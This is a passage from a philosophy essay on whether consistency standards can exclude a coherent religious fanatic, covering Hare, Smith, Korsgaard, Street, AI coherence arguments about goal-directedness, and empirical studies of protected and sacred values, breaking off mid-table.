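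The problem remains even in a theory that handles different levels of detail. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of a coarse description is the probability-weighted average of the values of the finer ones. Suppose that home is worth 10 to Maurice if he doesn't look like a coward and 0 if he does, and he thinks there is a 30% chance that he will. Home, described without that detail, is then worth 7. But if he knows that refusing to climb will make him look like a coward, the outcome he is considering is worth 0, and we still have to know which description fits his choice.

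Mamou's reply succeeds against the claim that moderate Humeans must allow every pattern of preferences. They can still criticize someone whose preferences form a cycle under a description that she accepts as complete. But Broome's argument still holds for choices. We can't tell from a list of what someone chose that she is inconsistent until we know how to describe the options, and Mamou concedes that an argument against the Humean might still succeed at the stage where we describe them.

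Anyone who tests real people for consistency has to decide which differences between outcomes count. If the testers rely on what people say they care about, they will catch a believer who admits she never noticed that her preferences form a cycle, but pass one who can draw a distinction from her doctrine wherever she needs it. A more elaborate doctrine therefore makes the test easier to pass. If the testers reject her distinctions, they have to decide for themselves which doctrinal distinctions matter. The doctrine-first believer needs none of these distinctions to pass.

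### Utility functions over whole histories

The emptiness problem arises in a more extreme form in AI safety. Some writers who expect capable AI systems to maximize expected utility infer that these systems will be goal-directed, meaning roughly that they will consistently act to bring about certain outcomes. Rohin Shah replied that any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of what happens.

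Suppose an agent decides in each of two years whether to keep the rite. Its policy is to keep the rite in the first year and then do the opposite of whatever it did before. To construct a utility function for it, we award a point for each year in which the agent does what the policy prescribes:

| History | Year 1 | Year 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, then drop | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep, then keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
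| Drop, then keep | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop, then drop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy produces the history with the highest utility, so the agent is a perfect utility maximizer. The same construction works for any other policy. Even the believer who pays the merchant three coins to get back to KH maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to that series of payments and 0 to everything else. A complete history includes every offer she turned down, so assigning utilities to histories splits outcomes in Maurice's way, as finely as possible.

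AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that a system can be coherent without having goals in the ordinary sense, like a robot that only twitches on the ground. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

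Coherence can still rule out some behavior if we limit what utility can depend on, and the twitching robot doesn't show that advanced AI systems will behave like it. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers an agent that acts over several steps in a world without chance, and lets utility depend only on the final state. Suppose the community can switch to any plan each year, only its plan in the last year matters, and its policy is never to switch. If it starts with KH, it keeps KH when it could have ended with DF, so the policy is optimal only if KH is at least as good as DF. It would also keep DF if it started there, so DF must be at least as good as KH. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so the policy is optimal only if the community is indifferent between all the plans.

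A policy of always moving to KF if possible, and otherwise to KH, passes this test easily. The limit also assumes that it doesn't matter how the community reached its final plan. The believer who values keeping a rite despite temptation would deny this. The post defends the limit as a description of agents that plan for distant results, which is a claim about what such agents care about, not about what they ought to want.

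A commenter on the post asked why we should expect an AI's utility function to depend on things we recognize, such as ordinary resources. One reply was that developers care about those resources and can measure them, so they will train systems to use them efficiently. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah's position. On her view, which AI Impacts sets out, something that becomes more coherent will probably stay close to where it started but be less conflicted. A creature that trades red balls for blue ones at inconsistent rates is likely to settle on a single rate, such as twelve blue balls for a red one, and unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin. If this is right, a muddled believer who becomes coherent will probably settle on a rate at which she trades the rite for food. She is unlikely to start wanting one particular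 series of payments to a merchant, but she is also unlikely to lose interest in the rite.

We could also allow only simple utility functions. This would rule out functions that reward a long list of unrelated choices one by one, so many odd patterns of behavior would count as inconsistent again. How simple a function is depends partly on the language we use, since we would have to define the rite first if we had no word for it. But with the word, "100 for the rite plus 1 for food" is about as simple as a utility function can be. By this standard, the believer does better than someone who tries to balance food, health, friendship and a dozen other things.

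Limiting utility to ordinary resources such as grain and money would exclude her, because KF and DF contain the same amount of food. Like the critic's rule, the limit would require her to be indifferent between them.

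## Would a stronger kind of consistency exclude the fanatic?

A rule against caring about the rite excludes the believer because of what she wants. Some moral philosophers have hoped to exclude people like her with a stricter standard of consistency instead. R. M. Hare held that a person's moral judgments must stay the same no matter who is affected. Michael Smith held that her desires must form a unified whole, and Christine Korsgaard held that anyone who values anything must value human beings. Whether someone meets these standards depends on what the outcomes are, so swapping KH (hunger with the rite) and DF (food without it) doesn't settle whether the believer can meet them.

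### Hare's debtor

Hare thought that moral judgments have two logical features. They are prescriptive, meaning that someone who sincerely thinks people ought to do something has an overriding desire that they do it. They are also universalizable. In *Hare's Error*, Gale quotes Hare's explanation that we contradict ourselves if we make different moral judgments about two situations while admitting that they have all the same universal properties. A universal property is one we can describe without naming anyone, so owing money is a universal property but being Napoleon is not.

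The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an argument that Hare based on these features in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says only that he *will* imprison A, there may be nothing to say to him. If he says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle, such as that creditors should imprison debtors when nothing else will get the money back. By that principle C should imprison B, and B is unlikely to want this. The argument still applies if B has no debts, because he must accept that someone should imprison him if he is ever in A's position.

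Suppose a priest says that poor families ought to give up their grain for the rite, while his own granary stays full. He could add an exception for priests, since a principle with exceptions is still universal if it names nobody. But he must then accept that he ought to go hungry if he is ever a poor farmer and someone else is the priest. If he can't accept that, he has to withdraw his claim about what the farmers ought to do. The four axioms alone would not require this, because they allow him to assign 100 units to a rite that uses other people's grain and nothing to a rite that uses his own.

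### The fanatic who accepts the rule

The devout believer needs no exceptions, because she thinks everyone should go hungry if the rite requires it and would want to go hungry herself if she belonged to the poorest family. Hare conceded in *Freedom and Reason* that his argument fails against such a person. He called her a fanatic, someone so devoted to an impersonal ideal that she will disregard her own interests for it, including those she would have in other people's positions. Hare's chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963) uses a fanatical fascist as its main example and sets out the case a liberal can make against him.

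Hare took some comfort in the rarity of fanatics. *Kant and the Sincere Fanatic* (1978) quotes his remark that there may be people fanatical enough to accept all the consequences of preventing racial mixing, but that "they are surely very few". Whether or not he was right about racists, the believer's position is more common, because many religious people fast willingly. Even if it were rare, that would not make her inconsistent. The humanitarian passes Hare's test in the same way, by agreeing that the community should drop the rite for the sake of food even if he were the most devout person in it.

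Hare's argument applies only to people who say "ought", so a believer who makes no moral claims doesn't have to take the test. Such a believer can want the rite above everything else without thinking that anyone ought to keep it.

### Giving everyone's preferences equal weight

Hare later tried to close the gap with an argument that he first set out fully in 1972 and completed in *Moral Thinking* (1981). It has roughly four steps:

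1. Someone who says what people ought to do is prescribing for every situation of that kind, whichever person she might be in it.
2. To think of a person in that situation as "I" is already to give his preferences some weight, as if they were her own.
3. She must therefore take on the preferences of everyone affected, each as strongly as the person who has it.
4. She can then settle conflicts between people as she would settle a conflict among her own preferences, by letting the stronger side win.

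Gale recounts Hare's example of a man who can park his car only by moving someone else's bicycle. The owner mildly prefers that he leave it alone. When the driver imagines being the owner, he acquires an equally mild desire that the bicycle stay put, and his desire to park outweighs it. If he owned the bicycle and someone else needed to park, he would reach the same verdict.

On this view, an ideal is one more preference, and its weight depends only on how many people hold it and how strongly. Suppose a hundred people are choosing between KH and DF, and we can measure the strength of each person's preference. If one devout person prefers KH with a strength of 10 and the other 99 each prefer DF with a strength of 1, DF wins by 99 to 10. If the devout person still insists on KH, Hare regards that as a kind of egoism.

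But if 20 of the hundred are devout, the rite wins by 200 to 80. Equal weight therefore excludes a fanatic only when the doctrine has too few fervent followers. It also requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which the four axioms don't allow.

Gale objects that equal weight doesn't follow from universalizability. A judge who always counts devout people's preferences twice still treats like cases alike, as long as she would do the same if she were one of the others. Gale grants Hare both logical features for the sake of argument and concludes that they are compatible with several moral theories. To get Hare's theory, we have to add the premise that everyone's preferences count equally. Gale is making much the same accusation about equal weight that Hare had tried to avoid about universalizability. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare insisted that universalizability was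 "no more than a logical thesis", because otherwise critics would accuse him of smuggling in a moral principle.

Hare's best answer is that the weight comes from the meaning of "I", as in step 2. He thinks that if I suppose I am Napoleon before Waterloo, I am prescribing that Napoleon get what he wants in that situation, other things being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that the meaning of a word can settle so much. If "I" committed me fully to Napoleon's wishes, I couldn't consistently want men like him to lose. Hare needs a weaker commitment, which gives Napoleon's wishes some weight but no more than anyone else's, and it is hard to see how logic could fix that exact amount. The believer can imagine starving in full detail, including how badly she would want food, and still think that the rite matters more than that desire.

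In this community, whether the rite goes ahead also depends on which preferences we count. Many of the believer's preferences concern what other people do, even people she will never meet. Suppose that if we counted only preferences about a person's own experiences, the strength of each devout person's preference for KH would fall from 10 to 2. The 20 devout people's preferences would then total 40, against 80 for food, so food would be chosen. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare left the range of preferences to count as "unfinished business".

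### Desires that form a unified whole

Michael Smith took a different approach in *The Moral Problem* (1994), proposing that an outcome is desirable if we would want it once our desires were beyond reasoned criticism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he lists the kinds of criticism he had in mind. Some apply to desires for means, which can rest on ignorance or be out of proportion to the desires behind them. Others apply to what he calls intrinsic desires, which are terminal preferences. We can criticize someone who doesn't want a thing for its own sake now but would if she imagined it vividly. We can also criticize her if her intrinsic desires are not suitably general, or don't belong to a maximally coherent and unified set.

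The demand for unity has some appeal because people already reason about moral principles this way. They start with judgments about particular cases, look for a principle that explains them, and revise any that don't fit. Someone who wants her neighbor's children fed but not the children across the street may come to want all children fed, because she can't find anything that explains the difference.

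The same process of unifying her desires could make the believer more dogmatic. Suppose she wants the community to keep the spring rite and the harvest rite, to light the temple lamp, and to pray before meals. A general desire that people honor the god would tie all of these together, but her desire for people to eat would not fit. She could make it fit by coming to want food only because well-fed people serve the god better, but food would then have no value to her apart from the rite. In the numerical version of her preferences, the 1 unit for food would disappear, leaving only the 100 for the rite.

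A stronger consistency requirement needn't exclude the fanatic, since she might find a general principle that covers both the rite and food. The humanitarian could also unify his desires in the opposite way, by valuing the rite only as a comfort to people. Smith accepts that people can want very different things for their own sake without their desires appearing to lack generality, coherence or unity. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, rejects the requirement, arguing that rational deliberation doesn't have to make our desires systematically justifiable. Rejecting it would protect people with unsystematic desires from the charge of irrationality, but would give no reason to bring that charge against the fanatic.

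### Would ideal reasoners agree?

Because unity allows such different results, Smith added a requirement of convergence, under which something is desirable only if all possible beings whose desires are beyond criticism would want it. Agreement among actual people is not enough. If they all wanted only pleasure, that would be an accident, and people in some other possible world might all want something else.

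The coherent dogmatist is therefore a serious problem for the theory. If she is fully rational and doesn't want what the humanitarian wants, convergence fails, and so does the claim that those things are desirable. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* makes a similar objection using Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal. It argues that Smith's reply to Harman is inadequate, and that on Smith's account, a single fully rational person with no desire to act morally would give us reason to doubt that there are any moral facts.

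Smith had reasons to expect agreement. A rational person's desires should match her beliefs about what is desirable, and beliefs respond to argument, so over time people should lose confidence in views that no good argument supports, and their desires should change accordingly. He expected more and more people to be able to reason this way as religious thinking lost influence and critical thinking improved. But this assumes that religious thinking leads people away from the right answer. A priest could just as well expect everyone to agree about the rite once skeptics lost influence.

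Smith now calls his argument for convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each has examined the other's premises and found satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. To know which of them reasons ideally, we need to know whose premises are credible. We can't define credible premises as those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because convergence was Smith's way of establishing that *anything* is desirable.

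In *The Moral Problem*, Smith had tried to avoid this circle by excluding people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now thinks that he never explained these faults without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would have. The same difficulty arises if we replace Scanlon with the believer. She may have studied the humanitarian's arguments for years and have an answer to each one. We could define arrogance as being unmovable by any argument, which would exclude everyone who is dogmatic about anything. But that would exclude a humanitarian who will never abandon the hungry, and it would not exclude a believer who puts the rite first but remains open to persuasion.

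### Smith's argument from agency

Smith has since offered a new argument, which he develops further in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025). He says that some kinds of things have their own standard of success. A parasite lives off its host, so the more successfully it does this, the better a parasite it is. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, so an ideal agent would be extremely good at doing what it has most reason to do. It would also do so robustly, meaning it would still succeed if circumstances were different.

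An agent whose desires are merely coherent and unified can easily fail to satisfy them. She may want different things next year and undo what she has done, or other people may get in her way. Smith argues that agents would succeed more robustly if they all had two further desires. One is that everyone have the abilities they need to satisfy their desires and to learn how. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities, unless that person is interfering with others. He proposes that anyone who lacks either desire is open to reasoned criticism, however coherent she is.

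This would be a problem for the believer, because starving people soon lose the ability to pursue anything, and taking a family's grain for the rite directly interferes with that family. She could still want the rite, but she would have to weigh it against two strong desires that protect other people, so giving 100 units to the rite and 1 to food would be hard to defend.

Smith argues that she ought to have these desires because it would be paradoxical if an ideal agent needed certain desires and nobody could be at fault for lacking them. She can reply that she never set out to be an ideal agent. Knowing what makes a good parasite gives nobody a reason to become one, and a world of secure, successful agents who have dropped the rite is still DF to her. Smith doesn't claim that the two desires are neutral. He says his new argument leads to conclusions about what is morally desirable, whereas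 in *The Moral Problem* he thought his theory had few such consequences, if any.

### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Korsgaard hopes to find a commitment that the believer has simply because she values something. Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can notice a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they need some principle. Korsgaard thinks this principle expresses the person's practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Someone might think of herself as a mother, a citizen or a follower of a religion. Some identities matter so much that a person would rather die than betray them, and for Korsgaard these give rise to unconditional obligations.

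So far, this argument suits the fanatic. If the believer thinks of herself above all as a keeper of the rite, she has an unconditional obligation to keep it. An egoist also has an identity of this kind. Korsgaard acknowledges that this part of the argument is formal and doesn't settle which identity a person should have.

She then asks why any of these identities should matter. She answers that human beings can't act without reasons and can't have reasons without some conception of who they are. Once the believer understands this, she has to regard that need as important, or her religious identity will lose its authority over her. Treating it as important means valuing her own humanity, her nature as a being who needs reasons to act.

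Korsgaard denies that consistency alone requires someone who values her own humanity to value everyone else's. It shows only that your humanity matters to you just as mine matters to me, and we might still have completely separate reasons. To reach the further conclusion, Korsgaard argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, are shared. If a stranger is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him, he can't hear your question as mere noise. He realizes that he would resent the treatment and think his tormentor obliged to stop. By understanding you, he has acknowledged that you are a person too, and so that he is obliged to stop.

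The believer can resist the argument at an earlier point. If asked why the rite matters, she will talk about the god, not her need for an identity. She may agree that she couldn't act without some identity but deny that this is why the rite matters, just as a doctor needs sleep to work but doesn't treat patients in order to sleep.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it may not change the fanatic's ordering. She already prefers KF to KH and can sincerely say that she values the hungry. Korsgaard notes that valuing humanity doesn't cancel a person's other obligations or always outweigh them, and she gives no account of how to settle conflicts between them. To exclude someone who values humanity but puts the rite first, we would need a further premise about which should take priority.

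### Caligula and Street

The best-known counterexample to Korsgaard is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who doesn't value other people at all and wants above all to torture them for fun. Levy's *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* credits the example to Allan Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. Caligula's beliefs are consistent, he chooses effective means, and none of his other values conflicts with his desire to torture. If a victim asks how he would like it, he can reply that he would hate it and would do anything to escape. He understands the question, but he enjoys torture partly because his victims hate it. Korsgaard would say that he has acknowledged a reason to stop, but he can answer that he has acknowledged only the victim's reason to resist.

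Sharon Street accepts that such a person is possible. She agrees with Korsgaard that things have value only because people value them, a view called constructivism, but she doesn't think that valuing alone has any particular moral consequences. On her account, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if their judgment that it is a reason holds up when they examine it in light of their other judgments about reasons. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, this means that a coherent Caligula might have no reason to refrain from torture. Many people find that hard to believe and consider it a serious objection to the theory.

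Street's account still lets us criticize people for getting things wrong by their own standards. Levy cites Street's example of someone who judges that she must get to Rome immediately but doesn't realize that she can do so only by plane. She has a reason to take a plane even though she doesn't know it. In another example, a woman judges that she should eat a bowl of chili and that she should live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, which she is allergic to. She shouldn't eat the chili, because her concern for her life is more deeply her own and supports many of her other judgments.

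That way of settling conflicts helps the believer. If she notices that keeping the rite will leave her neighbors hungry, her reasons depend on which concern goes deeper. If she has organized her life around the doctrine, her concern for the rite will usually go deeper. Street's account therefore protects any sufficiently deep commitment, as does the rule of keeping one's most settled preferences.

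Street doesn't expect to meet a coherent Caligula. She thinks people share many reasons because they share a human nature, and that this is a contingent fact about them. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, looks for a middle position between hers and Korsgaard's. He points out that contingent features other than our particular values also shape what we do. Someone who has learned to stand in line joins a line without weighing the advantages of pushing past. In a culture of honor, a man may challenge someone to a duel in much the same way, because his upbringing has made some options stand out and kept him from considering others. Walden argues that features like these help to determine which value judgments are correct for a person.

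If Walden is right, people could have more reasons in common than Street allows, though not as many as Korsgaard hopes. But an upbringing can also support a doctrine. If the believer has learned from childhood to treat the rite as beyond question, she may never consider dropping it. Walden's approach would give us grounds to criticize her only if other contingent features, such as her body or her way of living with others, counted against the doctrine. We would have to study her to find out whether they do, since it doesn't follow from the fact that she values something.

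Guardo denies that any conclusion about reasons follows from every point of view. Street made an exception for constructivism itself, which she thought anyone could establish from their own standpoint by considering how evolution has influenced human values. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually believes what her other beliefs make very likely, but thinks she shouldn't draw a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. If reasons for belief also depend on a person's own standards, as Street holds, Street's argument needn't convince Shannon. On the same view, a believer could make a similar exception for any conclusion that threatened her doctrine without violating her own standards.

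### Indifference to Tuesdays

A realist about reasons can avoid these results by denying that reasons depend on what a person values. On this view, a preference can be irrational however well it fits with the person's other preferences. A standard example is Parfit's man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday to avoid a milder pain on Wednesday.

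We can give him a utility function as easily as we can give the believer one. Let each unit of pain count 0 on a Tuesday and −1 on any other day. An operation that causes 10 units of pain on Tuesday then has a utility of 0, while one that causes 3 units on Wednesday has a utility of −3. If he ranks every lottery by expected utility, he chooses the Tuesday operation and satisfies all four axioms. The realist still calls him irrational, because the 10 units will hurt more and the day of the week makes no difference to how much that matters.

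Street defends the man with Future Tuesday Indifference by asking what happens when Tuesday comes. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes Street's two readings of the case. If the man's preferences change at midnight, he will wake up horrified and try to cancel the operation. He is then almost two agents in conflict, which may be why the case seems odd. If his preferences don't change, he will be as indifferent during the operation as he was before it. He may feel the pain with detachment, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and not really suffer from it. In that case his choice no longer seems so irrational.

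Chappell replies that the detached man is avoiding suffering, as most people do, and that his suffering happens to follow a weekly cycle. He isn't responding to the fact that it is Tuesday. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out the day by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, we need someone whose pain feels the same every day and who discounts it on Tuesdays only because of the date.

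Chappell therefore offers the man a choice between two sessions in an experience machine. One will cause intense suffering on Tuesday, but the machine will first make him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain. The other will cause moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he will suffer more just because of the day of the week, and Chappell thinks that is as irrational as it seemed at first.

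A similar distinction applies to hunger. If everyone who goes without food shares the doctrine, they may bear their hunger as a fast and suffer less than other hungry people would, so the humanitarian has less to object to. But if some of them don't believe in the rite, they suffer as hungry people ordinarily do. A believer who gives their suffering the same small weight can't justify this by saying that those people don't really mind.

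The realist can say that she is wrong to give it so little weight, though this will be harder to show than in the case of Tuesdays. Hardly anyone thinks that pain is unimportant if it falls on a Tuesday, and Parfit's man has nothing to say for the idea, whereas the believer has a great deal to say about why the rite matters. She may even be a realist herself, who thinks that the rite is supremely valuable whatever anyone wants and that the humanitarian fails to see this. Realism allows a coherent preference to be irrational, but we still need an argument about the rite and food to decide whose preference is irrational.

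### Which standards are formal?

Each of the three standards has a formal version that the believer can satisfy and a richer version that may exclude her.

| Standard | Formal version | How the believer meets it | What would have to be added to exclude her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalizability | Judge like cases alike | She accepts hunger for herself | Equal weight for everyone's preferences |
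| Unity | Have general desires that fit together | She organizes her desires around the doctrine | Desires to help others and not to interfere with them |
| Commitments of valuing | Act on reasons that withstand reflection by one's own standards | She reflects as a keeper of the rite | The value of everyone's humanity, and a rule that it outweighs the rite |

Convergence doesn't fit neatly into either version. Requiring all ideal reasoners to agree seems formal because it leaves open what they agree on. But if the believer counts as an ideal reasoner, they don't all agree, and if she doesn't, we need a reason other than convergence to exclude her.

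The additions in the last column would not exclude the same people. Equal weight allows the rite if enough people in a community want it strongly enough, even if a hungry minority objects. Smith's two desires would give that minority some protection regardless of the number of believers. Korsgaard's argument, if it works, would exclude Caligula, who gives his victims' humanity no value. Without the rule about conflicts, though, it would not exclude a believer who grieves for the hungry and keeps the rite anyway.

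## Are real dogmatic commitments coherent when tested?

The believer's preferences are coherent because we designed them to be. Real people who put a doctrine first may have cycles and gaps in their preferences, and if most of them do, a consistency test could rule out a lot of dogma in practice. Economists have measured how consistent ordinary people's choices are, and psychologists have studied what people say they would never trade. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on language models.

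### Testing choices without judging them

We can test whether a person's purchases are consistent, whatever she chooses to buy. We give her a budget, see how she spends it, change the prices and repeat. Suppose three households each have 100 coins a year to spend on candles for the rite and loaves of bread. In the first year a candle costs 1 coin and a loaf costs 2. In the second year the prices are swapped.

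| Household | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 20 candles, 40 loaves | 40 candles, 20 loaves |
| Devout | 100 candles, 0 loaves | 50 candles, 0 loaves |
| Humanitarian | 0 candles, 50 loaves | 0 candles, 100 loaves |

In the first year, the wavering household spent 100 coins on 20 candles and 40 loaves, although it could have bought 40 candles and 20 loaves for 80. This shows that it preferred the combination with more loaves. In the second year, it spent 100 coins on 40 candles and 20 loaves, although the combination it had bought the year before now cost only 80. This shows the opposite preference.

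This breaks the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she finds x at least as good as y. Under the axiom, she must not choose y when x would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of choices obeys this rule, there is a utility function that the choices maximize. He also proposed an efficiency index, the largest fraction of every budget that we can keep without finding a contradiction. If we count only 80 coins of the wavering household's budget each year, the combination it turned down would have used up the whole budget and the contradiction disappears, so the household's score is 0.8.

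The other two households score a perfect 1. In the first year, the devout household chose 100 candles when it could have bought 50. In the second year it couldn't afford 100, so its choices don't conflict. An absolutist who would never give up a candle for any amount of bread would buy the same things and get the same score.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a large experiment of this kind with members of a Dutch household panel. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one. For each choice, a computer drew a new budget line at random, which changed how many red tokens a person had to give up for a blue one. Consistency scores varied markedly, both within and across social groups. An increase of one standard deviation in consistency was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, so the score seems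 to measure something useful about how people make decisions. But someone who put every token in the blue account all 25 times would have a perfect score, however strange her reasons.

The experiment shows that many people are inconsistent about money and risk. To find out whether people are also inconsistent about their doctrines, we need to ask them about things they hold sacred.

### Values that people call absolute

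In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people refuse to trade for other things, especially money, which they called protected values. They proposed that these values are absolute rules about actions rather than their results, and five studies supported this. The more people resisted a trade-off, the more they tended to say that the amount of harm made no difference, that their own part in it mattered, and that they had a moral obligation. They also tended to be angry about the trade-off and to deny, through wishful thinking, that anyone needed to make it.

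Lim and Baron describe a question about whether it is wrong to buy the last share on special offer in a company that does something you object to. If you don't buy it, someone else will, and your decision won't affect the share price. A person who cares only about results has no reason to say that buying is wrong, but a person who cares about taking part does. Lim and Baron found the same properties of protected values among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and concluded that these values didn't come from posturing or from strong feelings alone.

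None of these attitudes has to break an axiom. Someone who refuses to take part in harm cares about who did it, and an outcome includes everything she cares about. The axioms also don't require her to care about amounts. A believer could rank lotteries by expected utility while subtracting 100 units if the priests break the rules of the rite, whether they leave one candle unlit or a thousand, and adding 1 unit if people eat. The wishful thinking is a fault in her beliefs about which choices she faces, and she could correct it without changing what she wants.

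### How firm is "never"?

People who state an absolute value may not have thought about what it commits them to. Baron and Leshner (2000) tested this in seven experiments in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* In the first, 50 students judged 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. In 57% of their answers, they said that no benefit could be great enough to justify the action. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would. They came up with one for about half of these actions, but withdrew only about 10% of their original answers.

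A person can't consistently think both that curing malaria would justify cutting down the forest and that nothing would. A later experiment with 63 people suggests that such contradictions are often only apparent. In 17 cases, someone said "never" at first and dropped it when asked again. In another 16, someone named a benefit that would justify the action and still said that no benefit could. In 11 of those 16, though, the benefit was of the same kind as the harm, such as saving many species by sacrificing one. The believer could make a trade like that by skipping one rite to save ten later ones, without ranking food any higher. There were only three cases in which someone clearly named a different kind of benefit and then repeated that nothing would be enough.

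Small risks exposed more conflicts. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine that they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the possible benefits from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. In some cases people said that they would accept the wheat only if there were no harm at all, or not even then. Yet when the benefit was certain, they often approved it in those same cases:

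| Chance of harm | Approval where people had a protected value | Approval where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

The people who ruled out any harm and then approved the wheat anyway would fail a consistency test, but the test would not necessarily make them less devoted. Someone who accepts a one-in-10-million risk of harm for a guaranteed benefit but refuses a one-in-10 risk values avoiding the harm at between 10 and 10 million times the benefit. The axioms allow any weight in that range, so she can become consistent by no longer saying "never", without changing her priorities. Baron and Leshner similarly write that a value may yield to a challenge and still be strong, because it takes a large benefit to outweigh it.

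In more than half of the protected cases, people didn't approve the wheat even at a one-in-10-million risk. Either an absolutist or a believer with a weight above 10 million could give those answers, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The people who did approve might have been rounding tiny risks down to zero, and a threshold of that kind can violate the axioms. Baron and Leshner tested this by asking 52 people about ten kinds of harm, varying the probability of harm and the number of occurrences (from 1 to 125). People were less willing to accept harm to a protected value, and their willingness fell further as the number grew. The effect of number was not detectably weaker for protected values than for ordinary ones, which fits a large finite weight better than an absolute rule. However, the software didn't let anyone rate a worse case higher, so some kinds of inconsistency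 could not appear in the results.

People also have more than one protected value, and they can't give each one absolute priority over the others. In another of the experiments, people imagined being president and having to cut one of two programs, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. Even when they had said both were protected, they called neither cut morally wrong in about two thirds of cases. They called both cuts wrong in only 7%. In 23% they said that choices like this can always be avoided, compared with 12% for ordinary values. A believer with two sacred rites would face the same problem in a year with enough grain for only one. She would have to rank or weight the rites, but she could put both far above food.

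People with strong protected values may even be more consistent than others in some respects. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) gave people environmental scenarios and described the outcomes in either positive or negative terms, as Tversky and Kahneman did with lives saved and deaths. People with few protected values showed a robust framing effect, which is a form of inconsistency, while people with strong ones showed none.

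### When thinking about the price is already wrong

People who accept some risks may still say "never" because they hold the values at stake sacred, as Katsafanas's fanatic does, and consider it wrong even to think about trading them. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call trading a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

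In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Some participants read that he decided quickly and easily, others that he found the decision hard and thought about it for a long time. They then rated the decision and how they felt about it, and Tetlock and colleagues combined the ratings into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7.

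In the taboo version, where the manager chose between a boy's life and money for the hospital, outrage averaged 5.41 if he kept the money and 2.45 if he saved the boy. Outrage was also higher if he decided slowly (4.48) than if he decided quickly (3.23). In the tragic version, where he chose between two lives, outrage was lower for a slow decision (3.18) than for a quick one (4.37). People therefore seem to admire careful thought when the choice is between two lives and to resent it when the choice is between a life and money.

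The participants cared about what sort of person the manager was as well as about the boy, and the axioms permit that. An economist might find this odd, since the boy survives even if the manager takes an hour to decide. The participants didn't violate completeness either. They clearly preferred saving the boy and thought a decent manager would too, so refusing to deliberate needn't mean being unable to compare the options.

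The same study suggests that what people hold sacred depends a lot on their politics. Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged and libertarians hardly minded, but each group could have been consistent.

A clearer sign of inconsistency is how easily people change their minds when a trade is described differently. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept trading a sacred value for a secular one if someone describes the trade as routine or as a tragic choice. If the description changes nothing they care about, they have accepted and refused the same trade, and no preference ordering fits both answers. They could become consistent by accepting the trade under both descriptions, or by refusing it under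 both, which would make them stricter than they were before.

### Offers that make a deal worse

Most of these experiments used invented situations that had little to do with the participants' lives. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of people with a stake in a real conflict: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in question. Some, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, also said they would reject any trade over the issue, however great the benefit to their people. This group included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

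Ginges and colleagues randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One set of deals for the settlers went as follows:

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
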